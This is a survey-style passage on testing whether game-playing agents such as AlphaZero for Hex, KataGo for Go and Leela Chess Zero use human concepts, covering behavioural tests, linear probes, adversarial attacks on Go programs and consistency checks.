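A behavioural test should give different results for an agent that uses a concept and one that only correlates with it. Cherep and colleagues cite a study of simulated walking robots in which a simple oscillator with no sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse while the oscillator kept working. Reward is more informative in a forced position, where the agent can't win without the right moves.

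The agent and the game also add randomness. Many agents sample their moves from the probabilities in their policy. Betten and colleagues remove this variation by fixing the game's random numbers and having the agent play its most probable move, which makes a test repeatable but shows only one of the things the agent might do. *ProbTest* (2025) instead uses statistics to estimate the probability that an agent breaks a requirement, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

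Finally, Lovering and colleagues score the network and the search separately, because a search can find a reply that the network alone would miss. Their agent searches only 64 positions per move, but in principle that is enough to try each of 40 replies once.

### Checking what the agent predicts

When an agent looks ahead with a learned model of the game, a tester can check its predictions as well as its moves. Lam and colleagues used their version of CheckList to test an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a two-player strategy game. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player can buy buildings in one lane. The buildings produce soldiers, which automatically march towards the enemy base and fight. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases.

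Before each purchase, the agent builds a search tree that looks two purchases ahead. One learned component picks out promising purchases, another predicts the map 30 seconds later, and a third estimates the probability of winning. Lam and colleagues store these trees in a database. A tester describes a prediction that should never or rarely occur, and the system finds every place where the agent made it. The rules are of three types:

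| Type of rule | What it checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| State | A single predicted state | There are immortals (a type of soldier) on the map, but no building that produces them |
| Transition | A state and the one predicted to follow it | The enemy's base gains health |
| Symmetry | Predictions for a state and its mirror image | When the two players swap sides, the predicted soldiers don't swap with them |

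The developers tried the method on a game the agent lost, although it won 80 to 90% of its games against a set of other agents. In 26,540 of the 103,520 transitions in the agent's trees (about 26%), the enemy's top base gained more than 5 points of health, where a full base has 2,000. In another 6,311 cases, the agent predicted damage to an enemy base in a lane where it had no buildings to produce attackers.

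Immortals appeared without a suitable building in 663 predicted states, 611 of them at the last decision before the agent lost. There were only two such violations for banelings, a cheaper soldier that the agent bought more often. The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with immortals. If so, the agent had probably learned case by case which building goes with which soldier, without learning the general concept that every soldier needs a building.

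These counts are less dramatic than they look because they all come from one game, and a single weakness in the model can recur thousands of times in the trees. They also don't show that the errors changed any of the agent's purchases or made it lose the game. To find out, the developers would have to correct the predictions and see whether the agent chose differently.

Lam and colleagues also asked seven graduate students to write rules. The students had taken a course in reinforcement learning but didn't know the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the remaining hour and a half. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and that 12 described things that should usually hold. The other 16 were wrong, so about one rule in eight could have flagged a correct prediction as a flaw.

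Over two thirds of the valid rules were new rather than adapted from the examples the students had seen. Some exposed surprising errors, such as the agent still predicting a chance of winning after losing a base. But the number of rules a student wrote was a poor guide to how many kinds of problem they covered. One student wrote 41 valid rules, mostly about the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered 10 of the 15 kinds of problem.

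The method works only if people can read the states in the search tree, so it can't check MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches over learned internal states. AlphaZero looks ahead using the rules of the game, so its tree never contains an impossible position. A tester could still apply symmetry rules to AlphaZero's forecasts, for example by rotating a Hex board 180 degrees.

### Testing a cooperative agent

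In a cooperative game, the right action often depends on a partner who may behave unpredictably. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each delivery.

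Knott and colleagues borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers write down an unusual input and the output it should produce. Their ten tests fall into three groups. In state tests, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In partner tests, it depends on what the partner is doing. In memory tests, the agent should have to watch its partner for a while to know how to respond.

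| Group | Situation | Response required |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on the counter | Deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on the counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | An unusual number of objects are on the counters | Carry on as normal |
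| Partner | The partner blocks the supply of something the agent needs | Take one from the counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, but the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

For each situation, Knott and colleagues looked for concrete cases in which the right response would be obvious to a person. For instance, the agent should fetch an onion if its partner is holding a dish. They discarded ambiguous cases, such as when the partner's hands are empty and the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish. They varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the positions of objects, and ran each test 50 times. They also watched trained agents play and turned some of their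 failures into new tests.

To check that their tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran them on a hand-built planner, which lists the jobs to be done and chooses one. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. They take these high scores as a sign that the tests measure reasonable behaviour. But the 75% is surprising, because the planner has almost no memory. It shows that an agent can pass most of the memory tests without remembering what its partner has done. For example, an agent that always does the next useful job will take over from an idle partner without noticing that the partner is idle.

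No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The tests also revealed differences that were not apparent from the rewards. A version of the planner fitted to human play earned an average reward of 77.7 with a range of simulated partners, and a model trained to imitate human players earned 71.8, but on the state tests the planner scored 81% and the imitator 21%.

Knott and colleagues then tried several changes to the training. The clearest result came from starting training games in situations taken from games between people, instead of always at the beginning, which raised nearly all the test scores. Average reward stayed about the same if the agent had trained with imitators of human players and fell if it had trained with planners, so a developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to make the change.

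Training agents with a mixture of imitators and planners, instead of only imitators, had the opposite effect. The agents earned more reward but did about equally well on the tests. The simulated partners used to measure reward were also half imitators and half planners, which probably favoured the mixture, and the whole gain in reward came from one of the four kitchens.

A failed partner test could mean that the agent doesn't understand what its partner needs, or just that it has never seen such a situation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem. They trained ten agents separately, each playing with a copy of itself, and then paired them with one another. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, the average score fell from 163 with a copy to 59 with one of the other agents.

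Gessler and colleagues then trained new agents that still played only with copies of themselves, but started each game in a situation taken from games between different agents. These agents scored 184 with a copy and 140 with a stranger, so the gap shrank from 104 points to 44. In another kitchen, it shrank from 61 to 8. They conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. Their new version hides some information from each cook, so a cook may have to work out the recipe from what its partner does.

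A guessing game illustrates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees only the bulb and has to name the animal. Pairs that trained together did well, but Bob often failed with a new Alice who pressed other buttons, because he had learned what particular bulbs meant. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got perfect scores with every Alice. Even this doesn't show that he used the concept of odd and even numbers, since he could have learned the answer for each bulb separately. Holding back a few bulbs during training and then testing him on them would distinguish these two explanations.

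Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having people play with the agents, but human behaviour varied too much to give clear results without very large samples. Later studies still use human partners, but with more specific measures. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with six kinds of agent and rated whether each had adapted to them or got in their way. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts collisions between the human and the agent per delivery. These measures show how well an agent works with people in ordinary play. But an agent may have few collisions either because it moves aside for its partner or because their paths rarely cross, and only a test that puts the agent in its partner's way can distinguish these explanations.

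## Does AlphaZero use the concepts that human Hex players use?

In Hex, a tester can often prove which move is right, whereas in Overcooked people had to judge what a sensible cook would do. Lovering and colleagues used this to test whether an AlphaZero agent that had learned Hex only by playing against itself uses nine patterns described in guides for human players.

### The game and the bridge

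On the diamond-shaped Hex board, Black tries to build a chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White from the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game can't end in a draw. Black moves first and always wins with perfect play.

Suppose the rows of a 9×9 board run from 1 at the top to 9 at the bottom, and the columns from a on the left to i on the right. Each row sits half a cell to the right of the row above. The cell e5 therefore touches d5 and f5 beside it, e4 and f4 above it, and d6 and e6 below it.

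If Black has pieces on e5 and f6, they don't touch each other, but the empty cells f5 and e6 each touch both of them. This is a bridge, and an attack on it goes as follows:

1. White plays e6, trying to separate the two pieces.
2. Black plays f5, which touches both e5 and f6, so the three pieces form a chain.

If White plays f5, Black replies with e6. If White plays elsewhere, Black can too, because both cells are still open. White can break the bridge only by making two moves there in a row. Hex players call this a virtual connection, meaning its owner can complete it whatever the opponent does.

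A few bridges can decide a game long before it ends. If Black has pieces on f2, e4, d6 and c8, they form three bridges in a row, and the first and last pieces each touch two empty cells on the nearest edge. White can attack any of these five connections, but each has its own pair of empty cells, so when White takes one cell, Black can take the other. Black has in effect won, though it needs five more pieces to complete the chain.

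### The other eight concepts

The table lists all nine concepts. The first seven are called "positive" because they show a player where to move, and the last two are called "negative" because they show where not to move.

| Concept | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Bridge | Two pieces can connect through either of two cells |
| Crescent | Pieces further apart can connect in several ways |
| Trapezoid | The same, with a different shape |
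| Span | The same, with a different shape |
| Edge | A single piece near an edge can always reach it |
| Bottleneck | The defender can hold off an attacker who is trying to break through |
| Escape | A piece further along lets the attacker break through |
| Dead cell | Neither player gains anything by filling the cell |
| Captured cell | The cell already belongs to one player in effect |

The nine concepts are not independent. The crescent, trapezoid and span all contain bridges, so an agent that had mastered the bridge would already know part of what it needs for these larger patterns.

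Bottlenecks and escapes both concern ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to break through and the other has to block every time. In a bottleneck, the blocking moves build up the defender's chain, so an attacker who continues the ladder eventually loses. But if the attacker already has a piece in the ladder's path, called an escape, connecting to it creates two threats at once, and the defender can block only one.

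An example of a dead cell is an empty e5 with black pieces on e4, f4, f5 and e6. White could use e5 only to connect d5 to d6, but those cells already touch. Black's four pieces already form a chain, and a black piece on d5 or d6 would touch that chain even without e5. So it makes no difference which colour fills e5.

Captured cells come in groups of at least two. If White plays in one of a pair that Black has captured, Black can play in the other and leave White's piece on a dead cell. White gains nothing by moving there, and Black doesn't need to, since the cells already count as Black's. In a close game, a player who fills a dead or captured cell effectively gives the opponent an extra turn.

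### The agent and its strength

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to study how playing strength grows with computing power. Lovering and colleagues studied one of the strongest 9×9 agents. Its network has 8 layers of 512 units, and its search examines 64 nodes (positions in the search tree) before each move. The network's design doesn't include the shape of the board, so the agent had to learn which cells touch.

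Jones measured strength against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones left out the swap rule, which human players usually use to reduce Black's advantage by letting the second player take over the opening move. Without this rule, Black should win every game with perfect play. Lovering and colleagues report that the agent won 92.2% of its games as Black against MoHex, so it plays very well but makes at least one serious mistake in about one game in thirteen. We can't tell from the win rate whether those mistakes involve bridges, ladders or something else.

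Jones saved copies of each agent during training, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint had been trained with a fixed multiple of the computation used for the one before. Researchers can test the checkpoints to see when the agent learned each concept. Lovering and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints of the main agent, although their supplement lists 20.

Because of this spacing, "halfway through training" could mean very early in terms of computation. Lovering and colleagues appear to measure progress by counting checkpoints, since their graphs begin at 5%, the first of 20. If each checkpoint had used 1.5 times as much computation as the previous one, the tenth would have used less than 2% of the total.

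### Building a test for the bridge

Each positive test is a forced position, which Lovering and colleagues built in four steps, shown here for a bridge between e5 and f6:

1. Place the pattern at a random position on the board. Here, Black gets e5 and f6.
2. Connect it to its owner's edges. Black gets e1 to e4 and f7 to f9, so that only the gap in the bridge separates Black from a complete chain.
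3. Add the opponent's threat. White gets a6 to d6 and g5 to i5, which leaves White needing only e6 and f5 to complete a chain of its own.
4. Add noise pieces to make the position legal. When it is White's turn, Black should have exactly one more piece. Black has nine and White has seven, so White gets one extra piece at random.

The script then plays e6 for White. The agent, playing Black, can choose among 63 empty cells, but if it plays anywhere except f5, White can play f5 and win. If the agent plays f5, it completes its own chain and passes the test.

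For each concept, they generated 100 boards and repeated the test with three random seeds. They recorded how often the search and the network alone each chose the right move, and how often that move's score was well above average.

Negative concepts, such as dead cells, need a different kind of test because they identify where the agent shouldn't play. Lovering and colleagues set up a board containing a dead or captured cell and had the agent play both sides to the end of the game. The agent passed if it never filled the cell. These tests included no opposing chain that would make a wasted move fatal.

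### Looking for the concepts inside the network

To test whether the network encodes each concept, Lovering and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer, which could only compute a weighted sum of that layer's activations. They generated 2,500 boards per concept, using about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. Boards with the concept contained the pattern at some position plus random enemy pieces. Boards without it had the same numbers of pieces, but with the pattern's pieces scattered, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces.

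These boards came in two versions. In the long-term version, the pattern was not connected to the edges, so using it would help the player but not win the game. In the short-term version, the pattern was connected to the edges, so using it was enough to win.

As a baseline, they adapted the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had introduced for language models. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe had to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as

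selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results for three probes, in percent and percentage points.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify each word more easily from the first layer, which would help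 it memorise.

For Hex, Lovering and colleagues kept the labels and scrambled the boards instead. They assigned each cell a random new location that was the same for every board, so the contents of e5 might always move to b2. A scrambled board contains all the information in the original, but the cells that formed a bridge no longer form one. They then passed the scrambled boards through the network, trained new probes on the resulting activations, and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from that of the original probes.

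Scrambling the board is a sensible control for a linear probe. It should make no difference on the raw board, because the probe can attach the same weights to the new locations. If a probe on a later layer does better with real boards than with scrambled ones, the advantage must come from how the network processes them. But the network was never trained on anything like a scrambled board, and it might process such boards badly in general. In that case, selectivity would be high partly because the scrambled boards are unlike those in training.

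Control tasks have other weaknesses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity means only that we can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features, so it doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task reflects only the probe. Its new probing method otherwise seemed less able to learn tasks by itself, but it scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. If the network's activations also help with the control task, subtracting the control score removes some of the network's contribution as well as the probe's.

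### What the network encodes

The probes detected every concept with accuracy well above the scrambled baseline. Lovering and colleagues found high selectivity for short-term concepts and slightly lower selectivity for long-term ones. They also varied which colour owned the pattern, whether the opponent had already played into it, and whose turn it was, but only the connection to the edges made a significant difference.

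Short-term concepts were easiest to read from the final layers of the network, and long-term concepts from the middle layers. This may be because the final layers feed directly into the choice of move and the forecast of the result, and short-term concepts determine both.

That also suggests another explanation for the probes' success on short-term boards. A player can force a win if the pattern is intact and connected to both edges, but usually can't if its pieces are scattered. A probe could therefore separate the two sets of boards by reading the network's forecast of who will win, without detecting the pattern itself. The forecast would be a cue for the concept, just as green was a cue for the exit. This objection applies less to long-term boards because the pattern doesn't decide the game there.

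A smaller problem with the comparison between layers is that the short-term and long-term versions did not test all the same concepts. Only the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span appeared in both. Lovering and colleagues probed the edge and ladder concepts only in the short-term version, and dead and captured cells only in the long-term version. Some of the difference between layers could therefore come from the choice of concepts.

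### What the agent does

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win games. Its results improved sharply about halfway through the checkpoints, and its playing strength rose over the same period.

The improvements came in a consistent order. First, the right move's score began to stand out from the average, although the agent often still played something else. The search then started to choose the right move, and the network's own first choice began to match it later. Lovering and colleagues interpret the early rise in scores as "pre-conceptual" information, which becomes usable around 60% of the way through training.

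AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the search, so it makes sense that the search improves first. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts and the network then learns them from the search. They point out that the order could have been different, because the network is also trained to predict results and could have learned to represent a bridge that way before the search used it.

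But "discovers" may be too strong a word for what the search does, because the search can pass these tests by trial and error. In the bridge test above, a search that tries f5 reaches a finished game and a reward of 1, whether or not anything in the program represents a bridge. The network's choice without search is better evidence of a learned concept, because the network can't try a move before choosing it.

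Search and training can also substitute for each other in ordinary play. Jones found that an agent trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the computation at each move. This fits the idea that the network gradually learns to do without search what it once needed search to do, though Jones measured overall strength rather than particular concepts.

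### Behaviour before representation

Behavioural test results also began to improve before probe accuracy did, and both levelled off near the end of training. The exceptions were the escape and the bottleneck, which the probes detected easily from early in training. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edges of the board and so have fewer possible configurations.

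An agent can use a concept before its network encodes it, because the search can find the right move when the network can't. The two measurements also test different things. In a behavioural test, the opponent has just played into the pattern, and the agent has to find one move. A linear probe has to determine from a simple sum of activations whether the pattern exists anywhere on the board. The network might handle the first task well while the second is still difficult, or it might encode the pattern in a form that the probe can't read.

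The order doesn't show that behaviour caused the representation to develop either. Pass rates and probe accuracy have different baselines, so when each one starts to improve depends partly on the threshold chosen.

Lovering and colleagues also examined when the network learned the layout of the board. They measured how similar the first-layer weights were for every pair of cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the weights most similar to a given cell's were nearly always its neighbours. This match began to improve only about halfway through training, after the first gains on the behavioural tests.

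This rules out a simple sequence in which the agent first learns the board and then learns the concepts that depend on it. The search follows the rules, and its positions already reflect which cells touch, so it can begin to find good replies while the network still represents the board's layout poorly. However, the measurement covers only the first layer, and later layers might have encoded the layout sooner.

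These patterns don't seem to be specific to one network. Lovering and colleagues repeated the main analyses on three other agents from Jones, with 8 layers of 256 units, 4 layers of 512 and 2 layers of 1,024. The two shallower agents won 92.2% of their games as Black against MoHex, the same as the main agent, and the 8-layer agent won 77%. All of them learned to use the positive concepts. But all four agents came from the same training program, so we can't tell from them whether a different version of AlphaZero would learn in the same order.

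### Moves that achieve nothing

The agent did less well on the negative concepts. Its results improved during training, but in about 25% of the tests at the end it still filled a cell that could not affect the outcome.

Lovering and colleagues think this probably has the same cause as the agent's slow wins. When the agent is far ahead, nearly every move leads to a win, so the search only weakly favours useful ones. MoHex avoids this because its programmers explicitly coded it to complete a winning connection.

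On this explanation, the agent may represent a cell as dead and fill it anyway. The test can't distinguish this from failing to represent it as dead, because it allows wasted moves that don't affect the outcome. A player who is certain to lose can also waste moves without affecting the outcome, and the agent plays both sides.

The 25% failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the games lasted. If each continued for 20 moves, an agent with about a 1.4% chance of filling the cell on each move would fail a quarter of the tests. But a player who filled 20 of 60 empty cells at random would fail only a third. Games between better players may also end sooner, leaving fewer chances to fill the cell. Some of the improvement during training could therefore have nothing to do with dead cells.

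An invariance test would address this problem better than the forced positions used in the positive tests. In a forced position, the agent could avoid the dead cell simply by finding the one move that doesn't lose. For an invariance test, a tester could take a board with a black piece on one dead cell and a white piece on another, and swap the two pieces. The position would remain legal and its value wouldn't change, so an agent that uses the concept should give the same forecast for both boards.

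### The limits that Lovering and colleagues acknowledge

The first limit is that Lovering and colleagues did not show that what the probes detected causes the agent's behaviour. The probes show that the network encodes the concepts, and the behavioural tests show that the agent acts on them. But the study did not check, for instance, whether the agent fails to defend a bridge on the same boards where the network fails to recognise it. Changing the network's activations and observing its moves would be a more direct test.

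The second limit is that in every positive test the opponent is about to win, so one could describe all seven concepts as interrupting a nearly complete chain. In the bridge example, Black could choose f5 because it completes the bridge or because it blocks White.

Lovering and colleagues reply that the agent still needs the concept to find the right block. This is more convincing for a large pattern, where the block may depend on what happens several moves later, than for a bridge, where White needs only one more cell. They also point out that the agent's results differed somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the concepts make some difference, though they admit that the results were similar.

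### Hex research since 2022

No one seems to have replicated the study independently, although the code and agents are public and all the experiments together took about 24 hours on a single GPU. Later research on Hex has addressed parts of the same question in passing.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examines a network that plays on a 19×19 board. Maps of its attention show which cells it gives the most weight. One map highlighted the black pieces needed for a winning connection but not the irrelevant ones. Another highlighted a virtual connection. These results suggest that networks also learn to encode connections on much larger boards. However, the maps are two selected examples from individual parts of the network, and an attention map doesn't show whether the agent would reply correctly to an attack.

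A Hex program in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (September 2026) is relevant to what search contributes. It judges a 13×13 position by counting how many empty cells each player still needs for the shortest connection. This count doesn't distinguish a bridge, which its owner can always close, from a gap that the opponent can block with one move, because both count as one missing cell.

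In one training run, the program played against a version of itself that didn't search. The table shows its score at different search sizes. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally strong.

| Simulated continuations per move | Score against the version without search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 25.0% |
| 800 | 59.0% |
| 1,600 | 100.0% |

A shallow search made the program play worse, apparently because the count treats all cells along a shortest path as equal, while the version without search also favours the centre. A deeper search improved its play, and the proposed explanation is that this search finds bridges and places where a path forks. Nobody tested this with positions built around bridges, and the figures come from a single run. If this explanation is right, the program plays as though it used the concept of a bridge, although no part of it represents one, and the program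 as a whole would pass a behavioural test for the concept.

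## How well do strong Go and chess programs apply known concepts?

The best Go and chess programs beat every human player, and in most positions they play as if they have mastered everything a beginner knows. But researchers have found simple concepts that superhuman programs apply unreliably. Some researchers designed tests for a known concept, and others searched for positions where a program goes wrong.

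### Ladders

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which Go players call its liberties.

A ladder can start when a white group has one liberty left. White extends the group, which gives it two liberties. Black takes one, White has to extend again, and the players continue in a zigzag across the board. If the path is clear, White reaches the edge, runs out of room and loses the group. If another white stone stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes, leaving Black with a long line of badly placed stones. Ladders in Hex work in a similar way.

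Two ladders in Go can start with the same shape but end differently because of one stone on the far side of the board. The starting shape is therefore only a cue, and the concept includes checking the ladder's path. Beginners soon learn to do this by following the diagonal and looking for such a stone.

A program that relies on search may have to look 30 or more moves ahead. Facebook AI Research (2019) points out that Monte Carlo tree search is poorly suited to this because it can give each correct move a high probability and still be unlikely to get the whole sequence right. For example, if each of 30 correct moves has a 95% probability, the probability of choosing all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Real searches return to moves that have done well, so this calculation exaggerates the problem.

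In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested how well a public reimplementation of AlphaZero played ladders. An early version of the program won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the final version was stronger. Tian and colleagues took the decisive position from each of 100 games with ladders, added rotated and reflected copies, and measured how often the program made a ladder mistake at different points in training.

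Tian and colleagues twice cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the network's parameters) to a tenth of its value during training. The program's ladder play generally improved while the rate was constant, and it got worse after a cut and then recovered. The program still made ladder mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 continuations per move generally reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

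The program still won despite these mistakes. Its forecasts dropped suddenly in some of the games against professionals, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not keep their advantage in those games.

Tian and colleagues at Facebook AI Research suspect that the network memorises particular situations. They attribute this to its convolutional design, which applies the same small filters across the board. They also suggest that the program needs extra training for each additional ladder length.

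The ladder test can't confirm this, because Tian and colleagues did not break down the mistakes by ladder length. If the network learns each length separately, leaving one length out of training should cause mistakes at that length but not on slightly shorter or longer ladders. If the problem is how far ahead the search can look, mistakes should increase steadily with length. The benefit of more search fits the second explanation, but search could also compensate for gaps in what the network had memorised.

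KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, doesn't settle the question either, because its network receives a hand-designed input that marks the stones a ladder can capture (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). If KataGo plays ladders well, that input may be the reason. A tester would have to train a version without it to find out what the network can learn from self-play alone.

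### Living groups

In Go, a group of stones is alive if its owner can keep it on the board whatever the opponent does. Players usually ensure this by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but can't play in either while the other is open.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo by any legal means, not to test this concept. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to win by capturing a large group that formed a closed ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before it lost the group.

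The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human player. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

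Other programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

In ordinary games, KataGo evidently judges very well which groups are alive. But the concept also applies to ring-shaped groups, which KataGo can misjudge, so by the definition used here it does not fully use the concept. KataGo's developer proposed that the network had learned a local rule for judging life that fails on larger groups. He suggested that the network's convolutional design might be responsible.

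Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the convolutional design causes this weakness by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program also misjudged ring-shaped groups, even on an 11×11 board, so the convolutional design is not the cause. The network might still use a local rule, though, since a transformer can learn one too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays only opponents with the same weaknesses gets little training that would correct them.

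### Attempts to repair KataGo

After Wang and colleagues described the weakness in print, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only a little search. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, it began to win again, still by capturing rings.

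Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive repair. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the repaired KataGo. The table shows how the programs did against an adversary trained to beat them.

| Program | Repair | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
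| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries differed in how long they had trained, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean KataGo got worse. The repairs did make attacks harder. For example, a new adversary trained against the nine-round variant won 81% of games when the variant searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

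The rings in these attacks varied in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues report that people find all the versions about equally easy to handle, while a program that had learned to handle one version often failed on the next. BERT's results were similarly uneven after extra training on HANS-like sentences. In the nine-round repair, 18% of the Go program's training games were against an adversary, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain its failures.

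Another adversary found a different weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network, which would give away two stones for no benefit when the rule against repeating a position stopped it from capturing back. The network made this mistake even though its input marks the moves this rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well against deeper searches.

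In Tseng and colleagues' games, Go programs fail to act correctly around ring-shaped groups. The paper concludes that the programs "fail to represent" these groups, but the games don't show that. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations differed sharply in a few places at one of the later layers, so the network may detect the ring without using that information correctly.

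The May 2024 network is the newest in these tests. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but there is little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness, because the transformer program also lost games.

### Chess positions that should have the same value

In most chess positions, nobody can say whether a superhuman program's forecast is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, get around this by comparing forecasts for related positions. They write the test as

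P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where P is a relation between the positions, f gives the program's forecasts, and Q is a relation that the true values must satisfy whenever P holds. If the forecasts violate Q, at least one is wrong, although the test can't tell which. CheckList's invariance tests are a simple case, in which the values should be the same.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero:

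- **Board transformations:** rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling should not change its value.
- **Recommended moves:** the value should stay about the same after the program plays the move it considers best.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the value.
- **Position mirroring:** swapping the two sides' positions should not change the value for the player to move.

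Leela examined 400 positions before each forecast, which is enough for superhuman play. Forecasts run from −1 to 1, as in AlphaZero, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the range. The table shows how often the difference exceeded each threshold.

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
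| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to 0% after that move, which allowed White to checkmate.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. The rates in the table therefore depend on how the researchers chose the positions, and pawnless positions are rare in real games.

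Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed some checks of each kind, even when it used an evaluation formula written by human experts instead of a neural network. So inconsistency alone doesn't show that a program has learned a shortcut. A program can also pass a check by making the same mistake on both boards. These results are from 2023, and newer versions of both programs may do better.

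### Parity in Nim

Some concepts are hard to learn because no cue correlates with them. Zhou and Riis (2022) studied this in *Impartial Games* using Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

A simple rule determines who is winning. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Heaps of 3 and 2 are 11 and 10 in binary, so the right-hand column has an odd number of ones. The player to move can win by taking one counter from the heap of 3, which leaves 10 and 10.

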